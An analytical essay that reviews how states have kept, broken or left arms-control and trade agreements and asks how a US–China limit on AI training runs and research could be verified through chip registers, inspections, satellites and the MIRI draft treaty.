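The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was deeper. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, and for thirteen years each side kept a team outside one of the other's missile factories to check what came out. The treaty still allowed both countries to keep missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft.

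New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellite images can show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. So each side declared what it had deployed and let the other make up to 18 inspections a year. In ten of these, officers at a base told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to examine. If a country had hidden an extra warhead on one in ten of its missiles, a single random check would have had a 10% chance of finding one. Ten checks would have had a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and thirty checks, over three years, a 96% chance.

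American officials told the Senate in 2018 that both countries had met the limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. By January 2025 the US State Department could no longer certify that Russia was keeping to the limit of 1,550 warheads. It thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit at times in 2024, but was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded it by a large number.

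### Breaches that stayed secret for years

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and possession of germ weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union was a founding member when the convention came into force in 1975. At about the same time it expanded its germ weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them under the cover of a civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Washington publicly accused Moscow of a breach in 1984, and a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain with details of the programme in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

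Moscow faced very few consequences. The convention's formal remedy is a complaint to the Security Council, where Moscow has a veto. Yeltsin ordered the work to end, and Russia agreed to receive American and British visitors, but the visits stopped within a few years without reaching the main military laboratories. In its annual report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the U.S. Department of State concluded that Russia had absorbed the Soviet programme and still had an offensive one. It pointed to costly renovations at a laboratory in Sergiyev Posad where Soviet scientists had turned viruses into weapons. New buildings could serve defensive research as well as a weapons programme, so the case against today's Russia is much weaker than the case against the Soviet Union.

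Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States says Russia began flight tests of a forbidden missile, the 9M729, in 2008. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile meant for ships from a fixed launcher on land. By the American account, Russia fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then a shorter distance from a mobile one, and so developed a mobile missile with a forbidden range. American intelligence agencies connected the two sets of tests, and Washington made the accusation public in 2014. Russia answered that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with armed drones and with missile-defence launchers in Eastern Europe.

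The United States left the treaty in August 2019. The Federation of American Scientists opposed the withdrawal but agreed that Russia had probably violated the treaty and the United States probably had not. It also pointed out that the withdrawal freed Russia to deploy more of the missiles. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

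Russia's record on chemical weapons shows that a state can largely comply with a treaty while secretly violating it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and finished destroying them under international inspection in September 2017. Less than six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists. In 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in Siberia after exposure to a similar agent. Laboratories working for the convention's inspectorate confirmed the type of agent in both cases. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the State Department attributed both attacks to Russia and concluded that it kept an undeclared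 chemical weapons programme. Russia denies this. Western governments expelled about 150 Russian officials and imposed sanctions after Salisbury, but these measures did not prevent the second poisoning.

### Breaches in plain view

Rivals found other breaches much sooner. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to place new early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside a country could help guide a national missile defence. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Soviet officials said for years that it was for tracking objects in space. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation,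 and the Soviet Union then tore the radar down.

The clearest American breach was missing the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline for destroying chemical weapons stocks. The convention gave members until 2007, with one possible extension to April 2012. By the later date, the United States had destroyed roughly 90% of the approximately 28,000 tonnes it had declared. It destroyed the last munition in July 2023, eleven years late. Communities near the remaining depots in Colorado and Kentucky had opposed incinerators, and Congress made the army develop alternatives. The United States reported the delay itself, and international inspectors watched the work. The other members let destruction continue with extra reporting, though Iran objected. Russia missed the same deadline by five years. These delays fit the managerial school's account of non-compliance well, since neither state gained any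 military advantage from destroying its old shells late.

China's best-documented breach concerns CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. China had promised under the Montreal Protocol to end production by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that global emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, when they should have been falling. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted to using the gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the rise to eastern China.

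Chinese officials said their inspectors had found only small illegal operations, too few to explain the figures. But the government raided factories, closed illegal plants and tightened its monitoring of the raw materials. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their level before the rise. No evidence has emerged that Beijing ordered the production. It failed for years to stop the companies responsible, then mostly succeeded once it came under scrutiny. Any government that promised to cap AI training would have the same duty to control private firms.

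In a January 2020 trade agreement with the United States, China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Both countries publish trade statistics, so anyone could check whether it did. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that China bought 57% of the total it had promised and, in effect, none of the extra $200 billion. The United States kept its existing tariffs on Chinese goods but did not use the agreement's procedure for imposing new ones.

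China's government wrote in an April 2025 policy paper that it had carried out the 2020 agreement faithfully and that Washington had broken it by tightening export controls and sanctions. Chinese officials also blamed the pandemic, which cut air travel and disrupted supply. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, particularly in aircraft and tourism, but the targets were unrealistic even before it began. To show that it kept its older promises to the World Trade Organization, China points out that it cut its average tariff from 15.3% in 2001 to 9.8%. American trade officials answer that subsidies and pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology have defeated the purpose of those promises, an effect that is harder to measure than a tariff.

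*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China's trade record is a reason to expect it to cheat on an AI agreement. It claims that China consistently takes the benefits of agreements while using state power to block enforcement. The only concrete example it cites is an article on the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. The failed purchases and the CFC-11 case are better evidence, but more mixed.

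### The disputed nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. It has never come into force because it still lacks nine of the ratifications it requires, including those of the United States and China. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. But all three have signed the treaty and say they observe a moratorium on nuclear tests.

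On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China and Russia of breaking that promise. He said that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and tried to hide it, and that Russia had conducted "super critical" tests, in which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, according to The Washington Times (2026). American officials later estimated that the Chinese explosion was equivalent to 10 tons of TNT, according to *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours arms control. The Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tons.

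The treaty's monitoring network recorded two tiny seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. But it can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tons or more, and its director said the data could not determine the cause. Norwegian seismologists detected a signal from the region of China's Lop Nur test site that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and they could neither confirm nor refute the accusation, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

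The alleged method of concealment, known as decoupling, is to set off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that decoupling in hard rock would probably make a blast look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-ton test would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The same study found that tests below 100 tons could help with safety checks and simple low-yield devices, so they would bring a limited military gain.

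China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests, which President Trump had threatened in October 2025. Once in force, the treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site at short notice. In October 2026 the American delegation at the UN called the treaty "unverifiable", although the United States is one of the states keeping it from taking effect. American and Chinese officials have since discussed the allegation in private. CNN reported that the two sides had considered visits to each other's nuclear sites, but senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had never proposed any. As of October 2026, the accusations against both countries had not been independently confirmed, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

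### Leaving a treaty openly

The United States has more often withdrawn from limits than secretly broken them. The ABM Treaty allowed either party to leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 because he wanted a national missile defence, and the treaty ended for both countries the following June. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The American withdrawal still affects which weapons Russia builds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Putin has said that Russia's new nuclear-powered cruise missile and other unusual weapons are meant to defeat American missile defences.

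The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres and kept planes away from part of its border with Georgia. The restrictions were obvious to the affected crews, and Russia may have been easing them. *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) reports that in February 2020 Russia let an American, Estonian and Lithuanian flight cover 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. The United States still left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia followed a year later.

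Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment, and the United States and others lifted sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The American withdrawal is harder to call lawful than the other three. The deal was a political commitment with no withdrawal clause, but the Security Council had endorsed it, and the Federation of American Scientists called the American conduct a violation.

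In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia would "suspend" its participation in New START but keep to the numerical limits, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. Washington called this legally invalid, then withheld its own data and refused Russian inspectors, but kept to the limits too. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired. Trump did not take up the offer, and when the treaty ended on 5 February 2026 he called for a better one. DiNanno argued that New START's limits made little sense while China was building weapons quickly and Russia had thousands of smaller weapons that the treaty did not cover.

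Six days later Russian officials said they would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. In February the State Department official Christopher Yeaw said he knew of no informal agreement to hold back, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). By August there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in making further offers, according to a source quoted in the Russian daily Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In November the three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that day that China would hold back only if the United States cut 2,000 weapons.

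In the repeated game described earlier, leaving an agreement with six months' notice does less damage than cheating in secret, because the rival has time to prepare. But leaving still removes the limit, and a country has little reason to give up an advantage if the other side's promise lasts only until its next election.

### The State Department as judge

Many of the accusations against Russia and China come from one document, the compliance report that American law requires the State Department to produce each year. Dodge and Hochberg, for example, cite it for Russia's violations. The department writes the report with the agreement of the intelligence agencies, and uses "violation" when it has determined that a country broke its obligations and "concern" when the facts or the law remain uncertain. The department expresses concern about Chinese military research on toxins and says it lacks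 the information to tell whether China dismantled its old germ weapons programme.

The same department also judges the United States, and it found full American compliance in its reports on 2019, 2020 and 2024. Washington reviews its own conduct when other governments raise a "legitimate" concern, so it decides which concerns are legitimate and whether it has complied. The 2025 report gives the dates on which the last two plants destroying chemical weapons finished their work, but that passage does not mention that they finished eleven years after the deadline. The report also finds American conduct consistent with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, a group of non-governmental organisations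 told the treaty's members that none of the five recognised nuclear powers could credibly claim to be meeting that duty.

Outside experts also object that the public version offers little evidence. The Federation of American Scientists complained that the 2020 edition put the details of alleged Russian and Chinese tests in a classified annex. It also noted that the report discussed Iran's nuclear work for seven pages without mentioning the deal that the United States had abandoned. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the 2021 edition as "information noise".

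Some of the department's findings have changed with the administration. In 2019 it wrote that China had "probably" carried out several weapons-related tests or experiments the year before, but Bugos and Masterson found that the first report under President Biden did not repeat this. According to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, the April 2025 report did not mention the explosion allegedly detected in June 2020. Analysts may have reinterpreted old data, or the government may have decided to release something it had kept secret. But the accusation came just after Trump threatened to resume testing, so outsiders have good reason to ask for the evidence.

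The report's track record is better than its critics sometimes suggest. In January 1984 it accused the Soviet Union of running a germ weapons programme and building the Krasnoyarsk radar, and Moscow eventually admitted to both. It also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in South-East Asia, known as "yellow rain", but scientists later found that much of the supposed evidence was bee droppings. The State Department has also published findings that were inconvenient for the administration in office. It certified that Russia was complying with New START while the first Trump administration was reluctant to extend the treaty, and did so again for 2021 while accusing Russia of two poisonings. Its findings that a rival has complied are therefore more persuasive than its accusations. Its findings about the United States are weak evidence unless someone else confirms them.

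### What the limits that held had in common

The ratings in the table are rough judgements, particularly on what each government wanted.

| Limit | Outcome | Could rivals see a breach? | Gain from breaking it | Did the parties still want the limit? | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Held | Yes | Low | Yes | No |
| INF missile destruction, 1988–91 | Held | Mostly | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
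| New START numbers while inspections ran | Held | Launchers yes, warheads poorly | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet germ weapons | Broken in secret | Poorly | High, in Soviet eyes | Moscow did not | No |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Broken, then corrected | Yes | Moderate | Yes | No |
| Russia's INF missile | Broken; US then left | In part | High | Less and less | Ended in 2001 |
| Russian nerve agents | Broken in secret | Only after use | Useful for killings | Only in part | At declared sites |
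| American chemical stocks | Eleven years late | Yes | None | Yes | Yes |
| Small nuclear tests | Disputed | Poorly | Limited | Unclear | Not yet available |
| CFC-11 | Firms broke it; China corrected it | Yes | Commercial | Yes | No |
| China's purchases, 2020–21 | Missed | Yes | Commercial | Doubtful | Not needed |
| ABM Treaty | US left | Yes | High, in American eyes | Washington did not | No |
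| Open Skies | Russia restricted it; both left | Yes | Low | Less and less | Flights |
| Iran deal | US left | Yes | Pressure on Iran | Washington did not | In Iran |

How states break their commitments seems to depend partly on how much their rivals can see. The longest secret breaches happened where rivals could see little, while visible breaches usually ended with the state correcting them or openly leaving the agreement. But visibility did not make China buy the American goods it had agreed to buy, or keep the United States in the ABM Treaty.

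Two of the three limits that held were backed by inspections, although states are also more willing to admit inspectors when they expect to comply. New START is a partial test, because its inspections stopped before its limits ended. In 2024, four years after the last inspection, American officials saw no large Russian breach of the limits. That suggests the two governments roughly kept to the limits because they did not want an expensive arms race, and that inspections mainly gave each of them confidence in the other. A larger breach might have followed if the limits had continued for another decade without inspections.

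The sceptics are right that Washington and Moscow have behaved differently while agreements were in force. Dodge and Hochberg argue that American institutions ruled out cheating, and there is no known American equivalent of the Soviet germ weapons programme. But the United States has left four agreements since 2002, and they no longer restrain it. Its partners have had to worry mainly that the next president would withdraw, while Moscow's partners have had to worry mainly about hidden breaches.

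The limits that held also allowed each side a substitute for what it gave up. Weapons designers moved their tests underground, and the armed forces kept medium-range missiles at sea and deployed the warheads New START allowed on modern launchers. A cap on the size of AI training runs would resemble these limits if laboratories could still improve their smaller models and sell their existing ones. A ban that also covered research would remove that substitute and so increase the incentive to cheat.

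Agreements between two powers have also become harder to keep when a third power outside them grew stronger. Neither the INF Treaty nor New START limited China, and American officials cited its missiles and warheads as reasons not to keep either treaty. A cap on AI agreed only by Washington and Beijing would face the same pressure if a developer elsewhere began to catch up.

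## Could a breach of a limit on AI research be detected?

The largest AI training runs fill industrial buildings, which satellites could see, as they could the Krasnoyarsk radar. But a better training method may begin with a few people and a handful of chips, and that work could stay hidden for years, as the Soviet germ weapons programme did.

Doubt about what a rival is doing already affects American policy. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes an interview in which Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of frontier AI became intolerable. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too.

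### Why proposals watch chips

Most proposals for checking compliance with a limit on AI rely on monitoring compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. Data, code and ideas are much harder to monitor because they are so easy to copy.

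Take a run of 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip that treaty drafters use as a unit of measurement, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip completes roughly 3.1 × 10^21 useful operations in that time. The run therefore needs

10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips.

A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 320 H100s, a hundredth as many. Each H100 draws 700 watts, roughly the average use of an American home. The table gives the power for the chips alone, before cooling. The last column is based on Scher and colleagues' judgements of how easily an outsider could find a site of each size.

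| Size of run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power for the chips | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 22 megawatts | Probably |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 2.2 megawatts | Uncertain |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.22 megawatts | Doubtful |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 2 kilowatts | No |

The first site needs heavy transmission lines, which even commercial satellites can photograph. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could visit every place with such a power supply, including aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had turned one into a data centre. The 320-chip site uses about as much electricity as a large supermarket and would not stand out from above.

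In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) were less confident about finding secret sites. They thought the search might work for data centres with more than 50,000 chips, which would leave out even the 32,000-chip site. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and a satellite picture is unlikely to show which ones contain AI chips. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several distant sites, each less conspicuous than a single large one. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommended tracking chips from the factory onwards and searching for hidden buildings only as a supplement.

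### How better methods shrink a training run

The table would also go out of date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute required for a given level of performance falls roughly threefold each year. At that pace, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 10,700 next year, 3,600 in two years and 400 in four. A developer could then build it at a site that outsiders would struggle to find. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold on its own.

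How much this matters depends on what the agreement is for. A company with many chips can use the better methods too, so the most capable models may still come from the largest sites. If the agreement is meant to slow down the leaders, inspectors could keep watching those sites. But if it is meant to stop anyone from building a system above some fixed level of danger, the number of sites to watch grows every year.

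Training runs may also become a poorer guide to what AI can do. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, points out that reasoning models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. He still considers training compute defensible to monitor in the near term, because a large run produces evidence before the model is finished.

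### What each method would reveal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country used its declared chips as it said, and that it has no undeclared data centres or collections of chips large enough for a violation. The table lists the main methods, with Scher and Thiergart's late 2024 estimates of how feasible each was and how long it would take to prepare.

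| Method | What it would reveal | Feasibility | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Who owns which chips, and where | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips | Whether the declared chips are there | High | Under 1 year |
| Guarded gates and cameras | Whether chips enter or leave a site | High | Under 2 years |
| Satellites | Large buildings and power lines | High | Under 1 year |
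| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites, runs or research | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on links between chips | Whether chips could train one large model together | High | Under 1 year |
| Power and network "signatures" | Whether chips are doing an approved kind of work | High | Under 2 years |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Whether the declared run happened as described | Medium | 1–5 years |
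| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | High | 2–4 years |
| A secure processor beside each chip | What the chip is doing | Medium | 2–5 years |

Only some methods of detecting a breach work without the other side's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil, Tom Reed and colleagues, divides them into national technical means, methods that need access, and methods that need rules about hardware. The first group includes satellites and intercepted messages, which are available now and are the only technical methods a state could rely on if its rival stopped cooperating. But they reveal much more about where a data centre is than about what it is computing.

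Inspectors can compare a register of chips with sales records. Suppose factories have sold five million AI chips and governments have registered 4.9 million. The records match to within 2%, but the missing 100,000 chips could carry out three simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Scher and colleagues argue that danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and very little on their share of the total. New chips are fairly easy to register because few factories make them. Older ones are harder, since millions were in use before anyone tried to track them all, and smugglers have moved some across borders.

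Counting chips does not show what they are being used for, and a chip does much the same arithmetic whether it is training a model or answering a customer. One of the simplest ways to tell the two apart is by how the chips are connected. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, while a much smaller group can answer questions on its own. Inspectors could therefore have the operator divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links within each group and slow links between groups. They could check the cables and monitor them by camera without reading any code.

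At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, one such group would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only about 226 days to reach 10^24, so the method works well for a high limit and less well for a lower one. The slow links could also prevent some legitimate uses, such as generating video, and improvements in training across distant sites could make the method obsolete.

Inspectors could also check the work itself. An operator could record everything needed to repeat a training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it on separate computers to see whether the results match. Those computers would report only whether the record was true. Both governments would have to trust these computers, and each would worry that someone had tampered with the chips during manufacture. Scher and Thiergart thought that gaining this trust might take years of joint engineering.

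The records can also understate the computation used, because developers often repeat calculations to save memory. A run recorded as 10^25 FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10^25. The difference, 5 × 10^24, is five times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Inspectors would need a reliable way to tell ordinary repetition from unreported work.

Location signals rely on the speed of light. If a chip answers a trusted server within two milliseconds of being called, it cannot be more than about 200 kilometres away by optical cable. The chip signs its answer with a secret digital key, and the method fails if anyone can extract the key. A secure processor in a tamper-proof box beside each chip would protect the key and could also report what the chip was computing. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a simple version for tracking location would take one to two years to develop and another to install. Engineers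 could add it to existing chips, but they would first have to find them.

The remaining source of evidence is the technicians, builders and researchers who learn something about a secret project. Inspectors can interview them without new technology, but how well this works depends on how many people know and how loyal or frightened they are. Despite its huge staff, the Soviet germ weapons programme stayed largely secret until one of its scientists defected. MIRI's draft includes a promise of asylum for informants and their families, which would help those who can reach another country. An American informant could also go to newspapers or the courts, so China would probably learn of American cheating more easily than the United States would learn of Chinese cheating.

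Baker and colleagues combine these ideas into six "layers", which they consider largely independent: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a breach, a figure chosen only for illustration, six independent layers would together expose it 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). But at a secret site whose chips carried no monitoring devices, only the last three would operate, and the chance would fall to 66%. It would fall further if the same loyal staff both kept quiet and lied in interviews. It therefore matters that the layers don't all fail for the same reason. Baker and colleagues also designed them for work involving thousands of chips over several months, which is larger and easier to detect than a 320-chip run.

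Most of the technology still has to be built. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research, but that physical access for inspectors could often make up for missing technology. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress towards secure controls inside chips and still expected them to take two to five years. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the technical layers of verification until engineers had made substantial progress on many problems.

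Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will require more testing and the involvement of public authorities and companies. The collaboration is useful because engineers from both countries would have to trust any verification equipment, but the paper does not commit either government to anything.

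### The draft US–China agreement

MIRI's draft applies many of these methods to one set of rules. A technical body would run the inspections, supervised by a council initially made up of the United States and China. The limits depend on the size of the training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved methods only |
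| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The technical body could make exceptions for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medicine. The main limit is still strict, at a tenth of the European Union's threshold for notification and a hundredth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's order. By the middle of 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to leave room for better methods and partly because nobody knows what size of run would produce a dangerous system.

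The draft covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in declared facilities that inspectors could reach from an international airport within 12 hours. Each country would have to submit a register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The country would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and count broken chips as working until officials had certified their destruction.

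Article V of the treaty requires countries to locate and consolidate every covered group of chips within 120 days. Under the timeline in the appendix, however, authorities would find the groups of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but could take up to two years to find the rest. Many owners of small clusters would therefore be in breach for most of that time, mainly because authorities had not yet found them.

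Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because that few would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They assumed that each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, which is possible with less precise numbers. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run would take nearly five years. Either way, inspectors would have a long time to find a small hidden cluster.

A large legal data centre is a more urgent problem because, with 100,000 chips, it could pass the limit in three hours on MIRI's assumption and in seven on the slower one. Occasional visits could easily miss this, so the draft requires continuous monitoring, which could include resident inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. If the technical body could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off.

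The draft is weaker at facilities that matter to national security, where it allows foreign inspectors less physical access and relies more on automated checks. Neither army would be likely to accept the agreement without this concession. But a government that wanted to train a forbidden model would probably do it at such a site, and the automated checks are the least ready part of the system.

If one side suspected a secret site, it could request a "challenge inspection". The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's order, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving before then. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the council could order one only by consensus, and its two initial members would be the United States and China. As written, either could block an inspection of its own territory, much as it can veto action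 against itself in the Security Council.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. An inspection there goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Under the MIRI draft, the other side could at least learn something from a refusal, and each government could keep using its own intelligence services. It would then have to decide how to respond to a suspicion it could not confirm.

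### Can anyone verify a ban on research?

The draft would also ban or control four kinds of research: methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to train it outside monitored sites, better ways to make AI chips, and better chip designs. Work on a particular use, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal unless it advanced general abilities. Scher and colleagues wrote that they were "not excited" about restricting research but thought a cap on training would not last without such restrictions.

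Under this proposal, detection would rely mainly on monitoring people. The leading AI companies employ an estimated 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations whose work came close to the forbidden areas.

The number of people to watch depends on how broad the ban is. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, the main chip companies employ around a million, and millions more know the basics of the field. Scher and colleagues admit that a small effort on an alternative kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and intelligence services could easily miss it.

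Inspectors might also find evidence of forbidden research after it was finished. The draft allows medium-sized training runs to use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique in the code would suggest somebody had broken the research ban. But inspectors would miss a discovery that a developer saved for a secret project or for use after leaving the agreement. The draft also leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unsupervised, although researchers often test new methods at small scale first.

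AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They would read internal messages, work logs and code, question staff, and check what every large job on the company's chips was for. The commentary argues that this would need little new technology, since most AI companies already record much of this information for their own purposes, and that inspectors could enforce even a ban on AI systems doing AI research without humans.

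That seems plausible for a company the inspectors know about, and it is the best available argument that someone could check compliance with a research ban. The commentary relies on sales records, satellites and electricity use to reveal hidden projects elsewhere. Those methods can find large numbers of chips, but not a small group of people working on an idea.

Automating AI research could make a breach harder to detect. MIRI's draft assumed, as of August 2025, that running existing AI models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing "automated AI development". If AI systems can do much of the research, counting human experts will reveal less about how much research a country is doing. But running many AI systems as researchers takes many chips, so inspectors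 might learn more from how a company uses its chips than from where its scientists work.

A research ban is also harder to define than a limit on training. Anyone with accurate records can add up the FLOP used in training, but an inspector may be unable to tell from a proposal whether a new method would "significantly increase" a model's abilities until someone tries it. The technical body would have to decide thousands of such cases, and each government would have an interest in lenient rulings on its own scientists' work. Inspectors inside the known laboratories could probably detect large, organised research programmes there, but the two countries could not be very confident that no forbidden research was happening elsewhere.

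### Checking and secrecy

Giving inspectors more access also lets them learn more that is unrelated to the treaty. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is why arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to show that a state is complying without giving its rival knowledge to use against it in a war, and for some weapons no level of access does both.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument in 2023 to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They asked how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart, and how thoroughly the technology is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Daley illustrates this with two of their cases. A missile silo has only one purpose and stays in one place, so satellites can do much of the checking. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and inspectors who enter the plant to find out which may also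 see a company's trade secrets.

A large data centre for frontier AI is as visible as a missile silo, but its chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might need to know how the chips were connected, how busy they were and what code they ran. They would then also learn how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis and how its best laboratory works.

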